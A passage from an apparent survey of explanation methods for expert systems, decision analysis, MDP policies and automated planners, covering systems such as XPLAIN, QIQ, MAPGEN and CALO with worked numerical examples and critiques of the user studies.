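According to the domain model, low potassium and digitalis both increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker to set the rhythm. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium therefore fits the pattern, and the automatic programmer fills in the method to produce an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if potassium is low. High calcium also fits the pattern and produces a second instruction.

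A patient may have both conditions, so the automatic programmer must combine the instructions. It checks that neither condition causes the other, because a single underlying problem should not reduce the dose twice. It also checks that having both is worse than having one. It then applies the reductions in sequence, and requires each to multiply the dose by a number below one, since repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

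When the finished program prompts for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the record of the derivation. It skips any steps the developer marked as of interest only to programmers. It then gives the larger goal of anticipating toxicity, followed by the facts that fitted the pattern: low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. Finally, it gives the resulting instruction to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same about the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

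This explanation has an advantage over reasons supplied afterwards because it cites the causal facts that led to the instruction being in the program. It also gives a cardiologist specific claims to dispute.

The need to state these reasons exposed a mistake in the old advisor. The program had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema failed XPLAIN's requirement that the effects of different sensitivities add up, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body. The correction therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. The reduction factor of 0.67 in the old trace was for myxedema, and nothing in that trace suggested that it was in the wrong place.

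XPLAIN could still produce a convincing justification for bad advice. If the developer enters a false causal link, the automatic programmer may derive a harmful instruction from it and cite the same link as the reason. The derivation also provides little justification for numbers, because the developer supplies the constants the program needs. A doctor can therefore learn why high calcium should lower the dose but not why the reduction should be a fifth.

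The approach also takes a lot of work, and Swartout rebuilt major portions of the old advisor but not all. He had planned to write the derivations by hand because he expected automatic programming to be too hard. From the evidence of one medical program, he came to suspect that once a computer has enough knowledge to explain a program properly, getting it to write the program is not much harder.

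### Fitting the explanation to the reader

XPLAIN could hide programming details from doctors, but doctors also differ in what they know. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a prototype that adjusts a causal explanation to the reader. The developer gives each concept in a causal chain a complexity score and an importance score, and the reader rates her own expertise from 1 to 10.

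The program includes a concept in its explanation if the concept's complexity is between the reader's expertise and two points above it. It also includes any concept whose importance is at least two points above the reader's expertise, and it always includes the first and last concepts in the chain. If the reader asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises by another two points. The example below explains how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones.

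| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
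| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program tells a reader with an expertise level of 3 only that overactive glands raise blood calcium, which causes stones. High blood calcium is too simple for the range set for a reader at level 6, but the program includes it because it is important. When the program leaves out a concept, it links the neighbouring concepts directly.

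The shorter answers are easier to read, but they don't show how uncertain the whole chain is. Each link has a certainty factor, and multiplying these factors gives only about 0.2 for the path from the glands to the stones, but the sample answers state each link as fact.

The prototype handles uncertainty better when it reasons from an effect back to a cause. For example, a doctor asks why bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The prototype first explains how this breakdown would produce bilirubin that ends up in the fluid. It then lists other possible sources of bilirubin, such as the mother's blood after an injury, to explain why the conclusion is uncertain.

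The scores are rough because developers assign them by hand and a single number for expertise cannot describe a doctor who knows hormones well and kidneys poorly. Wallis and Shortliffe discuss rating a reader separately in each area and name automatic scoring as future work. They report no test with users, so it is unknown whether doctors understood the tailored explanations better or made better decisions with them.

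### Why a trace does not work for a policy

MYCIN had to solve a problem similar to choosing a policy's best action. Once it had a list of likely organisms, it had to cover them with as few drugs as possible, taking into account earlier treatment and drug resistance. The original code for this step could not explain its choices. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey treats the step as an optimisation problem and describes the explanations he had to add.

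An MDP involves far more calculation than a rule-based expert system. For the Waterloo course-advising model, one round of value iteration over every pair of state and course would produce about 2.5 billion action values.

A student would learn little from even a short extract of a record of these calculations. Each step in a MYCIN trace has different medical content, so a doctor learns something new from it, but every step in value iteration applies the same equation to different numbers. The answer to WHY is always that the program needed this value to calculate another. Khan and his co-authors rejected traces for MDPs and looked instead for the few reward terms that are enough to justify an action.

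Swartout's separation of facts from methods carries over better to MDPs. An MDP represents transition probabilities and rewards separately, whereas MYCIN's certainty factors mixed likelihood with importance. A student can therefore ask whether a pair of courses ranked highest because she is likely to pass them or because the designer assigned a large reward to the requirement they meet.

However, the model does not contain the reasons behind those numbers. The Waterloo probabilities come from student records, which may show that students with a weak grade in a prerequisite often fail the next course, but not whether the cause is missing knowledge, a heavy workload or a harsh examiner. An adviser would need to know the cause to judge whether the probability will still hold after a new instructor takes over the course.

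## Turning expected-utility comparisons into words

MYCIN could display its rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but the rule did not help a doctor weigh the risk that the drug would blacken a child's teeth against the risk of leaving an infection untreated. For such a choice, decision analysts give each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the patient, and recommend the option with the highest expected utility. In the 1980s several researchers built this method into advisory programs, whose advice they trusted but found hard to explain without mathematics.

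### Sound advice that is hard to explain

The case for expected utility starts from a few axioms about consistent beliefs, preferences and choices. Anyone who accepts the axioms should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, report that many, but not all, people who examine the axioms find them compelling. They also stress that the theory does not describe how people decide. Psychologists had found that unaided judgment departs from it systematically. A computer may correct these errors, which is a reason to use one, but a doctor may not recognise her own thinking in the calculation.

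The designers of rule-based programs had hoped to avoid this problem by imitating human reasoning. In a 1990 conference paper, *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel replied that there was surprisingly little evidence that certainty factors describe human reasoning any better than probabilities do. Even a faithful imitation would reproduce people's mistakes. They asked whether designers had to choose between "the unreliable and the inexplicable", and looked for ways to explain probabilities in terms closer to how people think.

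Human decision analysts already addressed this problem by talking to their clients. According to Henrion and colleagues, analysts learned early that clients gain more from understanding why one option beats another than from the numbers or even the recommendation. Clients who help build the model find this easier to understand, but a doctor who consults a finished program has had no part in building it. Jimison, in *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models*, adds that uncertainty in both the data and the inferences makes it especially hard for users to trust such a model.

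### Comparing two branches of a decision tree

At Stanford, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan used expected utility to check whether one of MYCIN's rules was worth following (*Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, 1986). Their calculations and plots were meant for the engineers who maintained the rules. Langlotz and colleagues later described a program that wrote explanations for doctors (*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, 1988).

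The program worked on decision trees. A decision tree has branches for the available choices, for the uncertain events that may follow, and for any later choices, and every path ends in a consequence. The computer evaluates a tree backward from the ends of its paths, as in the two-term course example. IMI PROTECT's *Decision Tree*, a page from a European project on medicine safety, calls the averaging at uncertain events "averaging out" and the choice of the best option "folding back".

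Analysts could look at such a tree and give a client an intuitive reason for the result, and the program was designed to do the same. It first looks for differences in the shape of two branches, or in the values of their matching variables, that account for the gap in expected utility. It then selects an explanation technique, applies it to the most significant variables and produces a symbolic expression that justifies the choice. Finally, it turns the expression into English, leaving out all formulas, probabilities and utilities.

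In a hypothetical case, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient now or wait to see if a serious infection develops. Treatment makes infection less likely but has side effects.

| | Treat now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious infection | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Utility if no infection develops | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Utility if an infection develops | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expected utilities are:

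Treat: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

Wait: 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.73

The two branches have the same structure, so each number in one has a counterpart in the other, and all three pairs differ. A simple way to see which differences matter is to start with the figures for waiting and replace them one at a time with those for treatment. Lowering the probability of infection raises the total from 0.73 to 0.955. Adding the side effects lowers it to 0.765, and the slightly better outcome for treated patients who still get an infection raises it to 0.77, a change too small to mention. The sizes of these changes depend on the order of replacement, but the risk of infection and the side effects also cause the two largest changes in the reverse order.

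The symbolic expression therefore needs only two terms, the lower risk in favour of treatment and the side effects against it. In English, it becomes "Treatment is preferable because the reduced risk of serious infection outweighs the side effects." A doctor can check this reason against what she knows about the patient. If he has already had the infection and is immune, she can see that it does not apply to him.

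The doctor cannot see how close the decision is. If the risk of infection without treatment were 25% instead of 30%, waiting would have an expected utility of 0.775 and become the better option. The advice would also change if this patient minded the side effects a little more and rated that outcome at 0.75. If the risk were 60%, waiting would have an expected utility of only 0.46, and treatment would be clearly better. The sentence would be the same at 30% and at 60%, but the doctor has a strong reason to ask how the patient feels about the side effects only at 30%. Physicians knew about such close decisions. The 1988 paper by Langlotz and colleagues cites Kassirer and Pauker's "The toss-up", a 1981 article in a leading medical journal.

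One remedy is to tell the doctor what would change the advice, for example that waiting would be better if the risk of infection is below about 26%. This puts a number back into the explanation, but the doctor can compare it with her own estimate of the risk. Finding such thresholds is a form of sensitivity analysis, which measures how a conclusion responds to changes in its inputs. In *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, Strat and Lowrance (1989) used sensitivity analysis to build an explanation facility for programs that reason with belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities.

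Langlotz and colleagues suggested that explanations combining decision analysis with symbolic reasoning "may be more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians" than those from either technique alone. This claim concerns persuasion rather than whether doctors could spot bad advice.

### Choosing which objectives to mention

Many decisions are difficult less because of uncertainty than because people want many things at once. Klein and Shortliffe's *A Framework for Explaining Decision-Theoretic Advice* (1994) addresses how to explain such choices. It grew out of Klein's thesis proposal, *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (1987), which gives a rule for selecting which objectives to mention, with a worked numerical example.

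Klein first studied how people justify their choices. He interviewed twelve computer operators at an IBM research centre about a familiar crisis, in which space for files waiting to print is running out and a large file is held up by a broken printer. The operators ranked five responses and explained their rankings. Asked why waiting was better than installing a new printer, one operator said "cost!". He ranked copying the file to tape above waiting because tape was quick. He cared about both cost and speed, but each time he mentioned only the one that distinguished the two options.

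To reproduce this selectivity, Klein used an additive value function:

v(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an option's performance on objective i, such as its cost in dollars. The function vᵢ converts that performance into a score between 0 and 1, and the weight wᵢ is the objective's importance. Each product wᵢ · vᵢ(xᵢ) is the objective's contribution to the total. The table compares sending the file back to the user's disk with printing it on a fast printer that uses expensive paper.

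| Objective | Weight | Send to disk | Expensive printing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little extra work for operators | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Short delay for the user | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Output in the requested form | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Low material cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Fast clearing of the queue | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |

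When the user types WHY, the program compares the recommended option with its closest rivals. It first checks whether the recommended option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If so, it reports this and stops. Otherwise it calculates the differences in contribution and adds up the positive ones, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total size of the negative ones. Here, material cost alone gives 0.12, which is less than 0.15. Adding queue clearing brings the sum to 0.20, so the program includes both objectives in its explanation. Klein called any remaining positive differences "icing on the cake".

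In this example, the program does not mention the delay for the user, although it is the largest difference in the table and counts against the recommendation. Klein intended WHY to give only the supporting case. A second command, WHY NOT, compares the recommendation with an option the user names and reports both sides. It starts with the largest difference in each direction and adds positive ones until they outweigh the negative one. Only someone who asks WHY NOT about the expensive printer would learn that the user gets his output later if the operator sends the file to disk.

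WHY NOT also puts the size of a difference into words. The sample answer comparing the disk with output on cards describes cards as "slightly" better on the user's delay, but the disk as "much" better on the form of the output. These words are based on the unweighted scores, which differ by 0.2 and 0.9. An option can therefore be called "much" better on an objective that hardly affects the total. The user can ask for the weights separately.

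The weights depend on the situation. An operator told Klein that if the system is going down, "you go with the quickest". The proposal therefore allows different weights when the queue is extremely full than when it is only fairly full, and the sample answer to WHY includes the assumed situation. Users can also change the weights if an explanation doesn't convince them. A manager who reads that the program rejected a printer because of its paper costs may realise that the weight on costs is too high for an emergency.

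Klein had not implemented these methods in 1987 and warned that he was not yet ready to advocate them. The dialogues in the proposal are hypothetical. The interviews are good evidence that people leave out objectives that make no difference, but they do not show whether operators would accept a program's explanations or notice its mistakes.

### Explaining the probabilities

An explanation that compares utilities does not explain the probabilities it uses. The doctor in the invented case may accept that infection is worse than the side effects but want to know why the program puts the risk at 30%. Such probabilities often come from a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences and a table of probabilities for each variable.

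Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about small problems of this kind. In one, Harry starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat in the house. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking next door. Most people could say how each observation should change Harry's belief that he has a cold, and they almost never used numbers. More often than not they made up stories, such as "there is no cat, and the cold explains the sneezing", and judged which was more plausible. Others followed the effect of an observation from one event to the next.

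Henrion and Druzdzel built a prototype called QIQ that explains probabilities by telling such stories. In its model of the sneezing problem, the probability of a cold is 0.08 and the probability of a cat is 0.1. A cat brings on an allergy with probability 0.8, and a cold and an allergy each cause sneezing with probability 0.9. Two stories account for most of the probability:

- Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the cold makes him sneeze: 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065.
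- Harry has no cold, but a cat causes an allergy, which makes him sneeze: 0.92 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.066.

The stories that include sneezing have a total probability of 0.139. Given that Harry has sneezed, the first story therefore has a probability of about 47% and the second about 48%. The remaining stories involve both a cold and a cat. QIQ displays the two main stories and groups the others as "less probable". It then explains that the two are about equally likely because a cold and a cat are both rare. It concludes that a cold is slightly more likely than not, with a probability of 0.52.

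People can follow this explanation because they compare only a few stories, and QIQ mentions only the events that significantly distinguish them. But selecting stories by probability is risky when the user has to decide. A complication that kills one patient in fifty would disappear into the "less probable" group. Henrion and Druzdzel recognised this and suggested ranking stories by their effect on expected utility, so that an unlikely death could appear ahead of a likely but harmless outcome.

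The other strategy, qualitative propagation, follows the direction of each effect. Barking is evidence of a dog. A dog would help explain the paw prints, so they become weaker evidence of a cat. If a cat is less likely, so is an allergy, and a cold becomes a better explanation for the sneezing. Barking therefore makes a cold more likely, even though the two aren't directly related.

Two of these steps depend on "explaining away", where evidence for one cause of an observed effect reduces belief in another. Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when this happens. If a cold (C) and an allergy (A) are otherwise independent and Harry is sneezing (S), evidence for one does not increase belief in the other when:

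P(S | C, A) · P(S | no C, no A) ≤ P(S | C, no A) · P(S | no C, A)

In QIQ's model, nobody sneezes without a cold or an allergy, so the left side is zero. The right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and explaining away applies. The inequality can also go the other way. A fire needs both fuel and a spark, so if someone sees smoke, finding fuel may make a spark more likely.

This kind of explanation gives the direction of a change but not its size, so Harry learns that barking makes a cold more likely but not whether the change is large enough to matter. The method as Henrion and Druzdzel described it also handles only yes-or-no variables and networks with at most one route between any two variables, so it doesn't cover the many medical problems in which one disease affects a symptom through several routes.

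Both kinds of explanation use phrases such as "unlikely", which people interpret differently. Henrion and Druzdzel cite research showing that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon". After Harry has seen the paw prints and heard the dog, the probability of a cold is 0.44, which their own program, QIQ, describes as "fairly unlikely". It had described 0.52 as "slightly more likely than not". The phrases sound much further apart than eight percentage points. QIQ can print the number beside the phrase, so readers can use whichever they find clearer and may notice such mismatches. Henrion and Druzdzel reported that a first experiment suggested these explanations improve users' insight, but they wanted longer comparisons under more varied conditions.

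Pictures can show size without words or numbers. Lacave, Luque and Díez (2007) described how Elvira, a program for building Bayesian networks, colours an arrow according to whether the influence is positive or negative and draws stronger influences as thicker lines. Elvira also displays influence diagrams, which add decisions and utilities to a Bayesian network. A user can impose her own decision and compare the resulting probabilities and expected utilities with those of the recommended one. This can help a doctor who doubts the advice, provided she can read the diagram.

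### From a decision tree to a policy

These methods suit problems with a few steps. In the Waterloo course-advising problem, 21 pairs of courses with nine combinations of grades each give 189 branches a term, so a decision tree for three terms would have up to 189³ paths, or about 6.75 million. Even if the program compares only two pairs for the first term and assumes the student then follows the policy, 1,458 paths remain. Matching the two branches is also harder than in the infection example. The policy may recommend different second-term courses depending on which courses the student took first, so a grade on one branch may have no counterpart on the other.

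Klein's comparison of objectives is easier to extend, because it needs only a total for each objective. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, used such totals to compare whole policies. Their example is a robot that delivers packages in a building and has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. The robot's MDP combines these objectives in a weighted sum of costs, and its policy minimises the expected sum.

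For a task with a goal and no discounting, the expected total for objective i under policy π is:

Jᵢ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · cᵢ(s, a)

The term x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and cᵢ(s, a) is the amount each such step adds to objective i, for example its travel time. To explain a policy, the program takes each objective in turn and looks for another policy that improves it by at least a chosen amount while giving up as little as possible on the others. If no policy can improve an objective, the program says that the robot's result is already the best possible. Otherwise, it tells the user what the alternative would gain and lose. The robot might report that it could arrive five minutes sooner by another route, but that it rejected this route because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher.

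If the chosen amount is tiny, the alternative may be so close to the robot's own plan that the user learns nothing from it. The designer can set a larger target and let the program fall short when no policy reaches it.

Unlike the sentence about infection, this explanation keeps the numbers and gives them in units the user understands. Time and collisions have natural units, but intrusiveness has none, so the program counts places, for example five where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. The user can then decide whether five minutes are worth the extra collisions.

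Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations to spot a robot with the wrong priorities. They gave each participant a set of prices, such as a dollar for each second of travel, and asked whether the robot's route was the best one at those prices. In half the scenarios it was, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities. All participants saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw the explanations, which included one to three alternative routes. The researchers recruited 106 people online and analysed 297 answers from the 99 who had understood the task.

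The odds of a correct answer, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, were about 3.8 times as high with explanations as without. Participants were also more confident with explanations, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, and the participant should therefore have rejected its plan, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times lower, but participants were no less confident.

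This is better evidence than any from the 1980s work, because it measures whether people could tell a suitable plan from an unsuitable one. However, it does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the alternatives it contains. A participant with a calculator could work out the price of each route on the screen and pick the cheapest without reading why the robot had rejected the others. The researchers also set the prices, whereas real users may not know how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision.

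The participants could compare routes because a route can be drawn on a map. Sukkerd and colleagues left open how to present policies in general, and a student cannot look at two course-advising policies side by side. Telling her that one gives her a better chance of passing six electives and the other a better chance of covering three areas would not explain why she should take these two courses this term.

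## Explaining actions by plans and goals

A student who asks why she should take a course this term may want to know what it will let her do later. Automated planning researchers studied such questions in problems that are simpler than course advising because the result of every action is certain. In these problems, a planning program can record the purpose of each step and use that record to explain the plan.

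### Following the links to the goal

Classical planning starts from a known initial state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is a set of steps, ordered so that carrying them out from the initial state achieves the goal. In an invented example, an operator wants a boiler running, and a program gives her this plan:

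| Step | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open valve | None | Valve is open |
| Fill tank | Valve is open | Tank is full |
| Start boiler | Tank is full | Boiler is running |

A causal link connects a step that makes a condition true with a later step that needs it. One link runs from opening the valve to filling the tank, another from filling the tank to starting the boiler, and the last from starting the boiler to the goal.

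If the operator asks "Why open this valve?", the program follows the links forward. She cannot fill the tank until the valve is open, the boiler cannot start until the tank is full, and she asked for a running boiler. As with MYCIN's WHY command, she can take the answer one step at a time and stop when she is satisfied. The links connect physical events, rather than leading from evidence to a conclusion as MYCIN's did, so she can check them against the pipework.

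The links also explain the order of the steps. Suppose the plan has a fourth step, closing the valve again. The valve must be open for the tank to fill, so this step cannot come between opening the valve and filling the tank. If the operator asks why she has to wait before closing the valve, the program can show her the link that closing it early would break.

### Proving that a plan needs a step

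Many planners build large plans from the top down. They start with an abstract task, such as sending a picture, and replace it with smaller steps according to a ready-made method. A step can be in the plan because a later step depends on it or because it is part of a larger task. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) combined both kinds of reason in formal proofs that explain why a step is in the plan.

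Their system writes CR(s, p, s′) for a causal link in which step s makes condition p true for step s′. It writes DR(s, m, s′) if the planner added s when it used method m to break down s′. Nec(s) means that the plan needs s. Four rules establish this:

- CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s): step s achieves part of the goal.
- CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s): s makes a needed step possible.
- DR(s, m_top, top) ⇒ Nec(s): s was part of the original request.
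- DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s): s is part of a needed task.

Seegebarth and colleagues apply the rules to a plan for emailing a picture from a phone. To explain why the user should open the photo album, the system finds that she must do so before selecting a picture. She must select a picture before pressing "send by email", and pressing it is part of the task of sending a picture. That task was in the original request, so the proof ends there.

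The proof can contain only links and tasks that the planner used, so the explanation is correct if the planner is. Seegebarth and colleagues expected this guarantee to help establish trust. But if the planner's model has the wrong button for sending an email, the system will still prove that the user needs to press it.

A correct proof can also be a poor explanation. In the phone example, the system can prove that the user must send the picture because the goal includes attaching it to an email, but nobody would accept that as her reason. The designers therefore let the system define broader conditions, such as "picture transferred", which the user can meet by email, fax or multimedia message. The system can then explain that she is sending the picture because she wants someone to have it.

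The system usually found far more proofs than a user could read. In a test on a plan with 26 basic steps and 21 abstract ones, it had two seconds per step to find as many explanations as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961, and found every possible explanation for 37 of the 47 steps. Steps near the start tended to have the most, because many chains led from them to the goal. Seegebarth and colleagues left choosing the best explanation and testing with users to future work. The Ulm group later built its planner into an assistant for setting up a home theatre, which Bercher, Biundo and colleagues describe in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*.

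"Needed" here means only that the plan would fail without the step, and a different plan might not contain that step. If the boiler's tank also has a bypass valve, the program can prove that its plan needs the main valve, but the operator still won't know why she shouldn't use the bypass.

### When no plan exists

Sometimes the planner cannot find any plan, so there are no links to follow. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, proposed that the program should in that case offer an "excuse", a small change to the initial state that would make a plan possible. They had worked on a household robot whose vision system sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. The planner could not find a plan for a request that depended on that object, and they wanted the robot to be able to tell the user why.

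In one example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads there, and door 2 leads to room 2, but both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Many changes would solve the problem, including unlocking either door or moving either key to room 0.

Göbelbecker and colleagues narrowed these down. An excuse may not change facts that directly contribute to the goal, which rules out placing the robot in room 1. It is "acceptable" if no part of the change would be enough on its own, so moving both keys doesn't qualify. An acceptable excuse is "good" only if no other excuse would let the robot make the change itself. Unlocking door 1 fails this test, because the robot could unlock the door if it had the key.

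Some excuses explain each other. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could reach room 2, take the key to door 1 and then collect the key to door 2. If it started with the key to door 2, it could unlock that door. Both count as good excuses under the definition. A "perfect" excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, and the designer sets the cost of each kind of change.

An ordinary planner can find excuses if the problem includes extra actions that each change one fact and can be used only before the first real step. The changes the planner makes with these actions are the excuse. The extra actions have costs so much higher than those of real steps that the planner always chooses a lower-cost set of changes over a shorter plan.

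To test the method, Göbelbecker and colleagues deleted facts and objects from standard planning problems until no plan existed. A fast search that doesn't guarantee the lowest cost found most excuses within seconds, although some storage problems took more than ten minutes. In one damaged delivery problem, this search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while a search that guarantees the lowest cost took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5.

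These results cover speed and cost, not whether users could act on the excuses. An excuse is a change that would be enough to make the goal achievable, but it may not correct the fault that caused the problem. The method also doesn't change the list of actions, because there are too many ways to do so. If a designer forgot to include an action for unlocking doors, the program might suggest that a door should have been open, and the designer could waste time looking for a mistake in the initial state.

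### What rover operators and office workers asked

After the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, NASA operators drew up each day's activities with an automated planner called MAPGEN, which Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning* (Smith, 2013) lists the many people who had a stake in the plan: geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists, along with specialists in the rover's movement, arm, instruments, power and temperature.

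The operators built the plan together with MAPGEN. They selected activities and placed them on timelines, and could move them, lock them in place or remove them. They had less need to ask why an activity was in the plan, since they had often put it there themselves. It was harder to work out why a new activity would not fit. Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, developed automatic explanations for cases where an activity's time constraints conflict with those already in the plan.

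MAPGEN's planner kept track of time in a simple temporal network, in which each constraint limits the difference between two times. Suppose, in an invented example, that a rover wakes at time w. Its heater can start at time h, at least 20 minutes later. The camera needs 60 minutes of heating before it starts at time c, and it takes at least 30 minutes to finish, at time e. It must finish within 100 minutes of the rover's waking. The constraints are:

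w − h ≤ −20

h − c ≤ −60

c − e ≤ −30

e − w ≤ 100

When the program adds these up, all the times on the left cancel out, leaving 0 ≤ −10, which is impossible. These four constraints therefore explain the conflict, and the operator can ignore any others in the plan. She also knows that relaxing any one of the four by 10 minutes would remove this conflict. The network doesn't show which one to relax, but an engineer may know that the camera works after 50 minutes of heating.

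In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) note that when a scheduler puts an activity at an invalid time, the user can usually work out from the schedule which constraint is missing. When the scheduler leaves an activity out, the schedule doesn't show why. They think people need to understand the scheduler's reasoning to trust it and use it fully.

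MAPGEN had only a limited effect on how NASA planned other missions. According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007), experience with MAPGEN influenced the design of planning software for the next rover mission, Mars Science Laboratory. But apart from Spirit and Opportunity, NASA's planetary rovers before Mars 2020 had no automated scheduling of this kind, and staff made the schedules by hand.

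Office workers worried about using a program that acted for them and changed as it learned. CALO, an assistant that 22 organisations built with DARPA funding, carried out tasks using procedures that people had written or that it had partly or wholly learned. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes the part of CALO that answered users' questions.

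In one example, CALO has to buy a laptop. It must get three quotes, have someone sign an approval form and send an order to the purchasing department. A user who asks why it is getting quotes learns that this is part of buying the laptop. A full justification states that the task serves a goal the user accepts, that the conditions for starting it were met, and that a condition for ending it has not yet been met. A causal link lacks this last part, but a user who is waiting for a laptop may care about it most. She can learn, for instance, that the order is late because only two quotes have arrived.

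McGuinness and colleagues also interviewed 10 people who had used CALO for about two weeks. Most, with or without a technical background, were wary of results when they could not see the reasoning behind them, and they checked even results that looked reasonable. Many also wanted to know CALO's sources, and said that if they knew these, they could trust a result with little or no further checking. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008), a fuller analysis, identified eight themes in what users said about trust and concluded that explanations could address most of their concerns.

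The interviews are useful evidence of what people wanted after using a real system, which most of the physicians surveyed in 1980 had never done. However, the group was very small and included one of CALO's active developers, and the interviews did not measure whether explanations helped users catch mistakes. A user who stops checking once she recognises the source could miss an error in a procedure CALO has learned, so her greater trust might not be well founded.

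### Simulated pilots and soldiers

Designers of military simulations wanted explanations for training, because a trainee who has just lost a simulated battle learns more if he knows why the other side acted as it did. W. Lewis Johnson's Debrief (1994) explained the actions of simulated fighter pilots after a mission.

Debrief worked out the reasons for a pilot's decision instead of retrieving them from a stored list. As McGuinness and colleagues summarise it, the program reconstructed the situation in which the pilot made the decision, then changed the situation hypothetically to find which parts had been critical. Suppose a pilot turned back when low on fuel as an enemy aircraft approached. If he would still have turned back without the enemy aircraft, but not with a full tank, fuel was the critical factor.

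This kind of test requires only that the program can rerun the pilot's decision procedure, so it could also work for a policy. But changing one fact at a time can miss reasons. If low fuel and the enemy aircraft were each enough to make the pilot turn back, removing either one would not change the decision, and neither would appear to matter.

Van Lent and his co-authors built their 2004 system for *Full Spectrum Command*, a game for training US Army officers. The system recorded events as the game ran, so in the review afterwards the trainee could question the simulated soldiers under his command about a particular moment. Core and colleagues (2006) criticised explanation systems for simulations because each was tied to one AI program and was therefore hard to reuse. They also thought designers had ignored lessons from expert systems.

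In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) explained a simulated character's actions by its beliefs and goals. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a common design for programs that act, which CALO also used. In an invented example, a simulated firefighter closes a door. One explanation gives his goal, to stop the fire from spreading, and another gives his belief that nobody is left in the room. Both are accurate if the program used that goal and belief to choose the action.

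Harbers and her co-authors compared four ways of selecting an explanation for an action by asking 20 trainees which explanations they found most useful. Based on the answers, they recommended different types of explanation for different conditions. A trainee who already knows that firefighters try to contain fires learns little from being told this goal, but may not know that a room was empty. The study measured the trainees' preferences and did not test whether they made better decisions afterwards.

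### Why a policy has no single chain

In a classical plan, a causal link always holds because every effect is certain. A policy also covers the cases in which an action fails. Suppose the boiler's valve opens with probability 0.9, and the tank then fills with probability 0.9. If the valve sticks, the policy uses the bypass, and if the tank doesn't fill, it calls a technician. The causal chain from the valve to the boiler therefore holds only 81% of the time, and a chain of ten such steps would hold only 35% of the time.

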